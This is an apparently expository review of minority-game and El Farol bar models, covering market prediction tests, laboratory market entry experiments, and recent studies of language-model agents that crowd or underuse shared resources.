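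| Game | All 606 days | 202 trending days | 404 other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Majority | 57% | 66% | 53% |
| Delayed minority | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Delayed majority | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Half minority, half majority | 56% | 67% | 51% |

Over all 606 days, each game did better than at least 98 percent of 1,000 strategies that guessed at random. But most of this success came from the trending periods, in which the index moved in the same direction on at least two days out of three. Anyone who knew that direction could have been right at least that often by making the same forecast every day. The best games matched this, so they were good at detecting trends. In the other periods, none of the five games was clearly better than chance. The success rate also measures only whether a game predicted the right direction, so it leaves out trading costs and the size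 of each gain or loss.

*Grand canonical minority game as a sign predictor* (Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki, 2013) reports the highest success rate. Its predictor was correct about 70 percent of the time for futures on an index of the twenty largest companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, compared with 68 percent for a simple linear filter that forecasts each change from the one before it. The best strategy was to bet that the price would reverse. For AstraZeneca shares on the London exchange, the predictor was correct about 60 percent of the time.

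Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki did not think their predictor could make money. A trader's order goes through only at the next price, so the trader has to know how the price will move after that, but the predictor forecasts only one step ahead.

Their results also show why such forecasts are poor evidence that traders play a minority game. When the prices come from outside the model, the agents' choices no longer affect them, and the crowding that defines the game disappears. Minority and majority games then predict equally well, because agents in the minority version learn to prefer strategies that get the direction wrong, and the forecaster bets against them. The most accurate version had a single agent who held every strategy, so it was a method for finding patterns rather than a model of a market.

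### Is a market a minority game?

Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, argue that the minority rule misdescribes how traders make money. Suppose a share costs 100, and buyers outnumber sellers, so a trader's order to buy goes through at 101. If buyers outnumber sellers again, the price rises to 102 and the trader has gained 1, despite having been in the majority. If sellers outnumber buyers instead, the price falls back to 100 and the trader has lost 1. The profit depends on the next imbalance, so the payoff for an action a (+1 for buying, −1 for selling) should be

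a(t) × A(t+1), and not −a(t) × A(t).

Traders therefore profit by joining the majority while a trend continues and the minority when the trend is about to turn. In a simulated minority game with 501 agents, Andersen and Sornette found that the agent with the best minority score consistently did badly financially, while the one with the worst score did relatively well.

In their alternative, the dollar game, the price went to infinity or zero within tens or hundreds of rounds when agents could keep buying without limit. A majority that bought pushed the price up, which rewarded buying and kept the majority together. When agents could hold only one position at a time, prices looked realistic, with fat tails and clustered volatility. These agents place a new order only when they change their minds, so the number of orders can vary even though no agent waits for a strategy with a good record.

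Ferreira and Marsili, in *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, reply that traders do not know the next imbalance when they act, so they have to form an expectation of it. If a trader expects it to be −φ × A(t), the expected payoff is −φ × a(t) × A(t). A trader with a positive φ expects prices to reverse and behaves like a minority player, while one with a negative φ expects the trend to continue and behaves like a majority player.

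The expectation that a trend will reverse, or that it will continue, can prove correct if enough people hold it, because contrarians tend to cause reversals and trend followers tend to prolong trends. Yeung and Zhang report that both kinds of behaviour can sustain themselves, depending on how many traders of each kind there are. In the mixed games that Galla and colleagues review, the outcome can become completely unpredictable only if fewer than half of the traders are trend followers.

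Ferreira and Marsili also point out that agents in the dollar game score imaginary trades. An agent that bought in the last round works out what it would have earned by selling now, but does not have to sell. If everyone bought or sold and then did the opposite one round later, A(t+1) would equal −A(t), and the dollar payoff would become exactly the minority payoff. They simulated a less extreme case, in which two equal groups took turns to make new decisions, and volatility again behaved much as in the minority game. But this model builds in reversals by making agents undo every trade after one round, whereas real traders hold shares for very different lengths of time.

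Abstaining can also lead to minority behaviour. *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* starts from a delayed majority game, which is uninteresting by itself, and gives the agents different expectations about the price. An agent stays out when its expectation conflicts with its strategy. For a reasonable range of settings and memories longer than six rounds, the market then behaves like a minority game, although the rules don't reward being in the minority.

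In Tedeschi, De Martino and Giardina's *Coordination, intermittency and trends in generalized Minority Games*, each agent follows trends while price changes are small, and switches to betting against the majority when changes become large enough to seem risky. Trends form and break up, and volatility comes in clusters. When agents respond to the market's own history, even a slight tendency to follow trends greatly changes how the market behaves.

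The price tests suggest that how well these models describe real markets depends on the market and the time scale. Reversals in hourly exchange rates and Warsaw futures fit the minority rule, although they could also arise because trades alternate between a dealer's buying and selling prices. Jefferies and colleagues found that betting on reversals was no longer consistently best over longer intervals. Majority games predicted the Nasdaq better than minority games did during its trending periods.

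### Does volume explain extreme price moves?

In the minority game with abstention, extreme moves happen when many agents become active at once and choose the same side. Patzelt objects in *Instability and Information* (2014) that studies of real orders do not support this explanation, since large price changes do not generally come from large orders. A shortage of offers to trade near the current price seems to matter much more, because even a modest order can then move the price a long way.

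The usual price rule keeps liquidity constant even when the number of active traders changes. Suppose 60 of 100 active traders are buying on one day and 600 of 1,000 on another. With constant liquidity, the price moves ten times as far on the busier day. If liquidity rises in proportion to the number of traders, the price moves equally far on both days, because the change depends only on the proportion of buyers to sellers. The objection to constant liquidity does not rule out the model, since Bianconi and colleagues found similar results on taxes when they let liquidity vary.

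The timing of the swings is harder to reconcile with market data. Patzelt simulated 9,600 speculators and 320 producers who responded to 32 possible signals. Volatility built up slowly and ended abruptly, so it was high before the price reached a new peak or trough and low afterwards. Real markets appear to show the opposite pattern.

Patzelt adds that the large swings vanish when there are more than 32 signals or when the model includes noise. In about half of the simulations, the speculators left the market and never came back. Allowing agents to forget old results solves this problem, but the model then needs careful tuning, and its largest price changes still have an unrealistic distribution. Real markets are finite too, so the dependence on population size does not by itself rule out the model. Patzelt accepts that markets may sometimes behave like this model, but doubts that this causes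 most extreme price changes.

Patzelt's own model produces extreme price changes even though no trader abstains. Each of the 1,024 traders has one strategy, which responds to the directions of the last nine price changes. In every round, each trader offers either 85 percent of its money to buy shares or 85 percent of its shares for sale. Trading shifts wealth towards traders whose orders cancel predictable price changes. Once the predictable changes are gone, traders still respond to the random ones that remain, and the market can overreact to them.

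The sizes and clustering of the model's price changes were close to those of the Dow Jones Industrial Average over about 35,000 days. When traders responded to random signals instead of past prices, the changes were small and normally distributed. Trading volume can still vary in this model as wealth moves between traders, but extreme price changes can occur without a crowd of traders returning to the market.

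### Many models fit the same data

Andersen and Sornette give little weight to a model's ability to produce realistic statistics, because irrelevant models can do so too. Galla and colleagues acknowledge that most competing market models reproduce the stylised facts for some settings. *Social Physics* (2026), a survey of the field, extends the point to calibration, which means adjusting a model's settings to fit real data. If many combinations of settings produce the same patterns, a good fit may not identify the mechanism.

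Recent simulations with very different traders illustrate the problem. *TwinMarket* (2025) uses language models as traders, and its market has fat-tailed returns, clustered volatility and a realistic relation between volume and returns. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fits a simple rule to trading decisions made by language models. Agents using this rule followed trends and copied one another, yet their market's returns were close to normally distributed when orders had a moderate effect on the price. Increasing that effect produced fat tails without any change in the agents' behaviour.

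*Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) compares several versions of a market model with real data. Only the versions with trend followers met all the criteria for realism, and even these produced some patterns that were weaker than in the data. One suggested explanation is that the model leaves out investors' inertia, which would include a reluctance to trade.

A mechanism opposite to the minority game can also fit market data. *Collective Criticality through Adaptive Investor-Market Feedback* (Liu, Qiu and Guo, 2026) models investors who become more optimistic when prices rise, which pushes prices up further. When this feedback exceeds a critical strength, investors settle into shared optimism or pessimism. The model predicts that the market's response grows with the square root of the distance from the critical point. Liu and colleagues found a similar relationship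 between an index of American investor sentiment and stock returns, but they caution that this does not rule out other causes.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to fit a minority game with abstention to real prices. Researchers have fitted other kinds of simulator to very detailed data. *Alleviating Non-identifiability* (2024), for example, fits one to an hour of trading in a Chinese share, recorded every three seconds. Matching more features of the data at once reduced the squared error in the simulated price by 37.9 percent. But this simulator, like most of its kind, gives every order the same size, which limits what it can show about the role of volume.

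## Do people behave like the model's agents?

Researchers can learn little from prices about how individual traders decide, because many models fit the same data. In a laboratory, they can set the payoffs, control what people know and record every choice. Laboratory groups are much smaller than Arthur's hundred bar-goers, and most have three to 29 players. Many experiments use the market entry game, in which each person either enters a market or stays out for a fixed payment. This is the bar problem with a fixed payoff for staying home, although the payoff from entering often falls gradually with each extra entrant.

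### When staying home is safe

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported the first market entry experiment in 1988. The average number of entrants was very close to the market's capacity, a result he compared to magic. *The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2011) reviews later experiments that found the same result with different group sizes, entry costs and payments for staying out. However, Rami Zwick and Amnon Rapoport found in 2002 that average entry did not settle at the equilibrium when payoffs were not linear and mistakes cost much more.

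The exception matters because payoffs in Arthur's bar are not linear either. The evening goes from good to bad when the 61st person arrives. Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018) tested this kind of payoff in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*. Groups of ten played 150 rounds with a capacity of six. Going paid a fixed amount if at most six people went and nothing if more did, while staying home always paid a smaller amount. After each round, players learned their own earnings and how many people had stayed home. They saw the options only as A and B, in instructions that never mentioned a bar.

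| Value of a good evening | Attendance if all randomise in equilibrium | Actual mean attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Twice that of staying home | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Three times that of staying home | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Mean attendance was a little above capacity in both cases. People went more often when a good evening was worth more, as the equilibrium predicts, but the increase was less than half the predicted size.

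Kirman and colleagues also tested payoffs that first rose with attendance and then fell, as in a bar that is dull when nearly empty. Overall, average attendance in 16 of the 24 groups was statistically consistent with the equilibrium in which everyone randomises. In most of the other eight, too few people went.

An average can fit this equilibrium even when people go with different probabilities, so Kirman and colleagues looked at how often each individual went. They tested a model in which people mostly choose the better-paying option but sometimes explore the other, and everyone has the same tendency to explore. The individual attendance rates were inconsistent with this model in 17 of the 24 groups.

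Ido Erev, whose learning model Whitehead used to prove that bar-goers sort themselves, published market entry experiments with Rapoport in 1998. Twelve people played for 20 rounds. Average entry approached the equilibrium, and it did so faster when people had more information. Individuals also switched less often between entering and staying out as the game went on. Duffy and Hopkins thought 20 rounds were too few for sorting to appear, so they ran 100 in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (2004).

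Each of their groups had six people. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, $8.20 each to two entrants, and $2 less each for every further entrant, so capacity was two. To keep people interested, the researchers paid them for four randomly chosen rounds. Three groups played in each of three conditions. With limited information, people saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were playing with others. With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rules and learned how many people had entered. With full information, they also saw each person's choice.

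The table shows averages for the three groups in each condition. The last column, calculated from individuals' published entry rates, shows what volatility would have been if each person had entered at their own average rate, independently of the others.

| Information | Mean entrants | Volatility | Volatility if people had acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Aggregate | 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
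| Full | 2.2 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

If all six people had entered at random one time in three, volatility would have been 1.33. All nine groups had lower volatility than this, although one with limited information was only just below. With limited or aggregate information, differences in people's habits are enough to explain the lower volatility. Some people hardly ever entered and a few nearly always did, so fewer people's choices varied from round to round. There is little sign that people also offset one another's choices in particular rounds.

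With full information, entry was steadier than you would expect from these habits, partly because people changed roles during the session. Two of the three groups sorted completely, with the same two people entering every round from round 54 in one group and round 85 in the other. In the group that sorted by round 54, three people had competed for the two places, each averaging only $6.20 for ten rounds, until one gave up. In the other two conditions, people moved towards fixed roles more slowly, and no group had sorted completely by the end.

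Existing learning models predict that people gain nothing from seeing who entered, because only the number of entrants affects payoffs. Duffy and Hopkins found that seeing who entered helped a great deal. This may be because someone who sees the same two people enter every round can tell that both places are taken, while someone who sees only the total may still hope that one will become free.

Low volatility did not make entering worthwhile. In all nine groups, the average payoff over the 100 rounds was below the $8 everyone could have earned by staying out, because each extra entrant reduced the other entrants' payoffs. The groups could have earned the most by having members take turns entering alone, but no group did this.

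Duffy and Hopkins also examined what made people more likely to enter. With limited information, people responded mainly to how much they had earned by entering before. With more information, they responded instead to what they would have earned by entering in the rounds when they stayed out. Inductive agents likewise score strategies they are not using. However, Duffy and Hopkins's measure of missed earnings includes the crowding the person would have added, which the scores in the minority game ignore.

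People can also learn by copying others. In *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics*, Leady describes an El Farol experiment with human subjects and simulated agents. Before choosing a strategy for the next round, subjects could see some of the strategies their opponents had used and what each had earned. They routinely imitated the most successful ones. Play did not settle into a pure equilibrium, and imitation led to inefficient outcomes for the group.

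This resembles what happened when Challet and Zhang replaced the worst agent in a minority game with an exact copy of the best, which made fluctuations very large. It also suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. Players who see that someone else always enters have a reason to stay out, but if they see that a strategy has earned a lot, they have a reason to copy it, and the strategy then stops working.

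### When both choices are a bet

In the minority game, people would split evenly on average even if they chose at random, so it is more useful to compare how close to even the split is in each round.

Bottazzi and Devetag (2004), in *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, report a "quite remarkable degree of coordination" among people who received a fixed payment whenever they were in the minority. They kept the same five people together for 100 rounds and varied how many past results the players could see. With five players, at most two can win in a round, and players who choose by coin toss average 1.56 winners.

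*Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007) reports that players did not coordinate significantly better when they could see what each of the others had chosen, but seeing more than one past round seemed to help. Each person's choices were more closely related to their own earlier choices than to which side had won, whereas agents in the minority game base their choices on past results.

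Groups this small cannot test the model's prediction that learning can make fluctuations larger than chance would produce. In the theory for large populations, that happens when there are fewer than about 0.34 possible histories per agent. Five players who remember only one result have two possible histories, or 0.4 per player, and longer memories raise the ratio.

To learn why people choose as they do, Devetag and colleagues recorded the discussions of teams playing the minority game. There were 12 groups, each made up of three teams of three people, and each group played 100 rounds. A team earned €0.75 if it chose differently from both of the others, and nobody won if all three chose the same option. Tossing coins would produce a winner in 75 percent of rounds. Ten of the 12 groups did better than this, and all but one had more winners in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25. With three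 teams, more rounds with a winner means lower volatility, so most groups fluctuated less than they would have by chance.

Only 0.6 percent of the teams' suggestions about what to do were to choose at random, while about 80 percent simply named one of the two options. The reasons teams gave depended on what they could see. The table shows how often they referred to their own past choices and payoffs or to the behaviour of other teams.

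| What teams learned after each round | Reasons about themselves | Reasons about other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Which option had won | 47% | 40% |
| What every team had chosen | 18% | 67% |

Teams mostly reasoned about each other in simple ways, by trying to predict the next choice or looking at past ones. Only 4 percent of reasons concerned what other teams might believe, and teams that considered those beliefs tended to earn more than average. Over time, successful teams paid more attention to their own past successes and less to the other teams.

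Devetag and colleagues conclude that people mostly use simple, backward-looking rules. Agreement between the two people who classified the statements was only around the usual minimum standard, though the analysis uses only the statements on which they agreed. People may also suggest randomising less often when they have to justify a choice to teammates. But the teams coordinated about as well as individuals had in the earlier experiments, which suggests that discussion did not greatly change how they played.

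People are more willing to randomise when an experiment makes it easy. Devetag and colleagues describe a minority game experiment that Chmura and colleagues reported in 2010. People could let chance decide, but only a quarter did. A reinforcement learning model fitted most of the others well, and people mainly looked up their past payoffs. Models in which players form beliefs about what others will do predicted people's choices poorly.

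The economist Reinhard Selten and colleagues found that people responded to past payoffs in two opposite ways. In their 2007 experiment, people chose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds, and each road became slower as more people used it. The average number on each road stayed close to equilibrium, but the fluctuations did not shrink over time. Some tended to change roads after a slow journey, as simple reinforcement learning would predict. Others tended to change after a fast one, perhaps because they expected more drivers to choose that road next. Simulations that combined these two types with drivers who never changed roads closely reproduced the results.

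It is difficult to work out people's strategies from their choices alone, because many strategies can fit the same hundred rounds of choices. In *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014) asked people to write their strategies down. After playing some five-player games themselves, participants programmed a strategy for a computer tournament. They then saw how it had done and could revise it for the next tournament a week later. The participants with the five best strategies in each of the five tournaments won a prize.

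Participants produced 107 different strategies, which together coordinated about as well as players who toss coins, with no significant improvement over the five tournaments. The researchers then let the strategies compete in an evolutionary simulation, where successful ones became more common. Four fairly simple strategies survived, and they coordinated much better than the original mixture. None had done especially well in the tournaments, so a strategy's results against one set of opponents were a poor predictor of its results against another.

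*The Interactive Minority Game* describes an online version of the game in which one person plays against 94 computer agents. This setup can show how well a person does against many agents that follow the model's rules, but not how a large group of people would behave.

### Do people wait for a strategy to prove itself?

The market entry results suggest that people, like agents in the minority game with abstention, keep track of what they miss while they sit out. In the regressions by Duffy and Hopkins, people who knew the payoff rules and the number of entrants were more likely to enter if they had missed higher earnings by staying out. For each extra dollar that entering would have paid on average, the odds of entering were about 27 percent higher with aggregate information and 90 percent higher with full information.

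There is less evidence for a participation threshold. Duffy and Hopkins assumed in their statistical analysis that the odds of entering rise smoothly with missed earnings, so it would not reveal a point where people suddenly became willing to act. When the payoff for staying home is fixed, it is also hard to tell whether someone stayed out because they expected a crowd or were abstaining.

If people wait until a strategy has succeeded before acting on it, fewer should enter at first. Kirman and colleagues found that people in most versions of their game entered less often early on and more often towards the end. But in six of the nine groups that Duffy and Hopkins studied, entry was higher in the first half than in the second. Early caution is therefore not a general rule, and where it occurs, people may just be learning how the payoffs work.

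da Gama Batista, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Do investors trade too much?*, studied a market that people could stay out of. The 201 participants traded in nine markets, each with 15 to 29 people. They started with 100 francs in cash and in each round decided whether to hold only cash or only shares. Without trading, the share price would have grown by about 2 percent a round, with large random movements. Buying pushed the price up and selling pushed it down, so each order made the trader's own price worse. The best plan was to buy at the start and never sell, which would most probably have earned a profit of about 640 percent over 100 rounds if everyone had followed it. People also earned money for accurate price forecasts, so that they would not trade just for something to do.

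Everyone played two sessions, and in both they traded far more than the best plan required.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which people traded | 29% | 12% |
| Average profit | 0.75% | 92% |

People who traded more ended with less money, and those who took more risks in a separate lottery test tended to trade more. If the participants were using a participation threshold, it did not protect them from trades that lost money on average. Trading fell in the second session, which would fit a rule that makes people stop after poor results. However, some participants had discovered that they should buy and hold. The random price movements were also the same in both sessions, which may have helped anyone who remembered them.

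The forecasts help explain why people stayed out. People holding cash expected a return of about zero, while those holding shares expected about 2 percent. This fits the idea that people take part only when they expect to gain. But the model's threshold depends on a strategy's past performance, and da Gama Batista and colleagues measured only people's price forecasts.

Holding cash also differs from abstaining in the model, because someone who has just sold shares may be betting that the price will fall. In this market, people who stayed out missed an average gain of 2 percent a round, while in the minority game without producers, agents who play lose on average.

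Participants tended to enter and leave the market together, especially in the first session. On a scale where 1 means everyone acts alike, their synchronisation was about 0.57 in the first session and 0.50 in the second, compared with about 0.35 if they had acted independently. They could not communicate, so da Gama Batista and colleagues attribute the synchronisation to the price history they all saw. Buying was more synchronised after a fall in the price and selling after a rise. There were no crashes. The experiment cannot show whether shared strategies caused the synchronisation, as they do in the model, because nobody recorded which strategies people were using.

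None of these experiments tests a participation threshold directly. Researchers could do this by giving people a few fixed strategies for the minority game, showing them each strategy's record, and letting them follow one or sit out for a fixed payment. They could then vary the records, while keeping the strategies' actual chances of winning the same, to see whether people start to act at a particular success rate. Asking for a forecast in every round would help separate people who distrust all their strategies from those who expect to lose for some other reason.

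## Do language-model agents share a limited resource any better?

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models take the place of Arthur's bar-goers. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to a written prompt. Each round, an agent's prompt typically describes the game and its recent results, and the model replies with a choice. Unlike an inductive agent, the model has no fixed list of scored strategies. Most groups of these agents shared the resource no better than agents choosing at random would have, and some did much worse. In some experiments the agents went too often, and in others they reasoned alike and made the same choice at the same time. Results also vary between models, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

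### Agents that go too often

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. For 1,000 steps, the agents could move and send messages to others nearby. The bar counted as crowded when it held 12 or more agents, and only those inside learned whether it was. The prompt set no goal or payoffs. Most agents headed for the bar anyway, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above 12.

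The agents did respond to crowding. Those inside chose to stay where they were 76 percent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 percent when it was crowded. Agents who had been inside longer were less likely to leave. Agents usually gathered in groups before entering the bar, but they went in separately when the prompt described a library instead. Takata and colleagues compare the result to people settling for something good enough. However, the prompt set no penalty for discomfort, so we can't say that the agents in the crowded bar chose badly.

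In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten agents running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play for 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar earned 10 if at most six agents went and −2 if more did, while an agent that stayed home earned 1. Going therefore earned an agent either 9 more or 3 less than staying home. By the mixed-equilibrium formula, each agent would go with probability 0.71, and a visitor would find the bar uncrowded 3/(9 + 3), or a quarter, of the time. Agents would then expect to earn 1 a round from going, the same as from staying home.

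The prompt said that going was "usually the better choice", which is false in this equilibrium. Ilami and Heydari chose the wording and the capacity after pilot runs, to avoid a game in which nearly everyone stayed home. They measured the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. The table compares the average payoffs over 12 runs with what other behaviour would have earned.

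| What the ten agents do | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Exactly six go every round | 821 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 510 |
| Language models that see only past attendance and their own record | 192 |
| All stay home, or all randomise in equilibrium | 128 |
| Language models that also see everyone's past choices | 125 |

Attendance swung between crowded and quiet rounds. Seeing what others had done made the group worse off, and with full information it earned slightly less than if nobody had ever gone out. Agents in the bar game tended to move away from what the agents they observed had just done, rather than imitate them. A shared reaction to the same information may therefore explain the loss better than Ilami and Heydari's suggestion that observation spreads harmful behaviour through a group. Among the networks they tested with 40 observation links, the payoff was lowest, at 110, in one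 with two tight clusters, where agents in the same cluster saw many of the same choices.

### Are more capable models worse at sharing?

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) report that larger models overloaded a shared resource more often than smaller ones. They ran 43 experiments, each with three or four agents, a capacity of one or two, and 30 to 100 rounds. Gains and losses were both one point.

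With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds for the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 53.8 percent for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Mori and Johnson compare these rates with agents who go independently with probability C/N, where C is capacity and N is the number of agents. For four agents and a capacity of two, this probability is 1/2, and an overload occurs when three or four go:

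4/16 + 1/16 = 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

For three agents and a capacity of one, the probability is 1/3, and an overload occurs when two or three go:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or 25.9 percent.

This baseline makes average demand equal to capacity, but the agents were told to maximise their own payoffs. With four agents and a capacity of two, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying away wins if all three go. These two cases are equally likely when each agent goes with probability 0.653, which produces an overload in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this rate, which is the standard game-theoretic prediction for these payoffs, and only the larger models clearly exceeded it.

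The comparison between larger and smaller models is also poorly controlled. The experiments differed in capacity, group size, the method of adding randomness and the personality that the prompt gave each agent, and Mori and Johnson report no confidence intervals. Personality alone had a very large effect. These are the results for groups of three larger models with a capacity of one:

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with an overload |
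|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

A different mix of personalities could easily account for the gap of 19 percentage points between the larger and smaller models.

Mori and Johnson also say that the agents formed "tribes", which are clusters that a statistical procedure found afterwards by grouping agents with similar behaviour. The agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were. On average, agents in the three clusters requested the resource in 85, 59 and 20 percent of rounds. Personality prompts explain part of the difference, since 73 percent of optimists fell in the first cluster and 58 percent of cautious agents in the last. The clusters are hard to reconcile with the main result. Of the 20 larger-model agents in groups of four, 19 belonged to the middle cluster, whose members took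 part in an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. If overloads occurred in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54 percent of rounds, because each overload needs three of the four agents.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using two models from the same family with the same neutral prompt. Eleven agents played a minority game and saw the last three results. When all of them ran on the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, volatility equalled the chance value. When all ran on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 2.6 times as high. The Flash-Lite agents lost an average of 0.26 points a round and the Pro agents 0.40, compared with 0.25 for agents that toss coins.

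Chong and colleagues also mixed the two models. They reasoned that a capable agent can profit from a crowd that slightly favours one option, much as speculators profit from producers. Suppose Flash-Lite agents choose the favoured option with probability ½ + ε, and Pro agents choose the other with probability q. The two tendencies cancel when the share of Pro agents is

2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Their estimates, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, put this share at 14 percent, or between one and two of the eleven agents. A single Pro agent earned 0.11 points a round more than the others, though this could easily be chance. When there were two or three Pro agents, they had no advantage, and when there were six, they earned 0.33 points a round less than the five Flash-Lite agents. These results suggest that a capable model can do worse when many agents use it, but each condition had only one to three runs,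 with 50 rounds analysed in each.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that sophistication does harm when capacity is below about half the population and helps when it is above. The seven agents in this study used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models, which are tiny by current standards. Each model saw only a string of recent attendance figures and gave a probability for each possible next number. Separate code added up the probabilities of all numbers within capacity to get f, the forecast chance of finding room. The agent then went with probability

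p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f),

where p is a disposition that Johnson added. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. In the more sophisticated populations, agents used different models and adjusted p as they learned.

When capacity was three or less, these populations overloaded the resource more often than agents who tossed coins weighted to match capacity. When capacity was four, they overloaded it less often, and when it was five or more, hardly ever. The added disposition may explain most of this. Its starting values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if all the models make the same forecast, expected attendance is 3.5 whatever that forecast is, which exceeds a capacity of two but is well within a capacity of five. The crossover at half the population may therefore depend little on the language models.

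The most sophisticated population also formed groups, which reduced overloads by 12 percentage points when capacity was two. Johnson programmed the grouping rule separately from the language models, and says that whether agents would form such groups on their own remains an open question. Johnson describes the simplest population as identical language models, but its results are calculated for independent coin tosses. The advice to use "identical cheap firmware" when a resource is scarce therefore works only if the devices randomise independently.

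### Why similar agents crowd together

Several of these papers blame correlated reasoning. Agents that run on the same model and see the same history tend to reach the same conclusion, so they form a crowd with no anticrowd to offset it. Mori and Johnson give a formula for the effect. If each of N agents goes with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

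N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In Chong and colleagues' all-Pro groups, the correlation was 0.16. This makes the factor in square brackets 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, which matches the volatility they measured. In a large population, even weak correlation can greatly increase the variance. For Arthur's hundred bar-goers, a correlation of 0.06 would raise it from 24 to about 167, close to the variance in the long run of his code. Experiments with three or four agents can therefore miss most of the effect.

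Correlation explains Mori and Johnson's results less well than they suggest. If four agents go half the time on average, at least three can be present in no more than two-thirds of rounds, however closely their choices are correlated. An overload rate of 72.5 percent therefore means that the agents also went too often. In the groups with a single personality, the agents' choices were no more correlated than those of the coin-tossing control. The optimists overloaded the resource because each went about 90 percent of the time.

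More direct evidence suggests that copies of a model struggle to differ from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Chong and colleagues asked 16 models to give a different answer from another language model, for example when naming any city in the world. They report that two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs of people.

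Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, show how shared reasoning can keep a group in a bad outcome. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. If each agent had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. Agents knew their own recent journey times, and the researchers varied what else the agents were told each day.

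| Daily message | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's journey times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

With no message, almost every agent changed roads every day. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 the other. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. This resembles the alternation in the crowded phase of the minority game.

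With the warning, about 96 percent of agents used the same road and kept using it. Most of their stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion, although such reasons may not reflect how a model chose. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but the pattern lasted until the runs ended after 100 rounds. As with Arthur's shared forecast, the prediction failed because so many acted on it, but these agents did not learn to distrust it.

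People did much better than the agents. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads, whether they saw the previous day's journey times or the warning. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, because the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The warning also made agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini less likely to take the emptier road, but unlike the GPT agents, they did not settle on one road.

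### Giving each agent a different number

If agents choose alike because their prompts are alike, varying the prompts might spread out their choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), using two servers. Server A could complete six jobs in a round and server B two. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. A status report still listed A as out of service, but every agent saw evidence that a request to A had just succeeded.

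The group could complete eight jobs by using both servers. Agents choosing independently could average at most 7.4, by each choosing A with probability 0.74. But GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so about six jobs were completed while B stood idle. If the other eight agents chose A, the ninth would have had a 6/9 chance of success there and a certain success at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

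Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to the prompts without saying what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group saw the same number, or each saw a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
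| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

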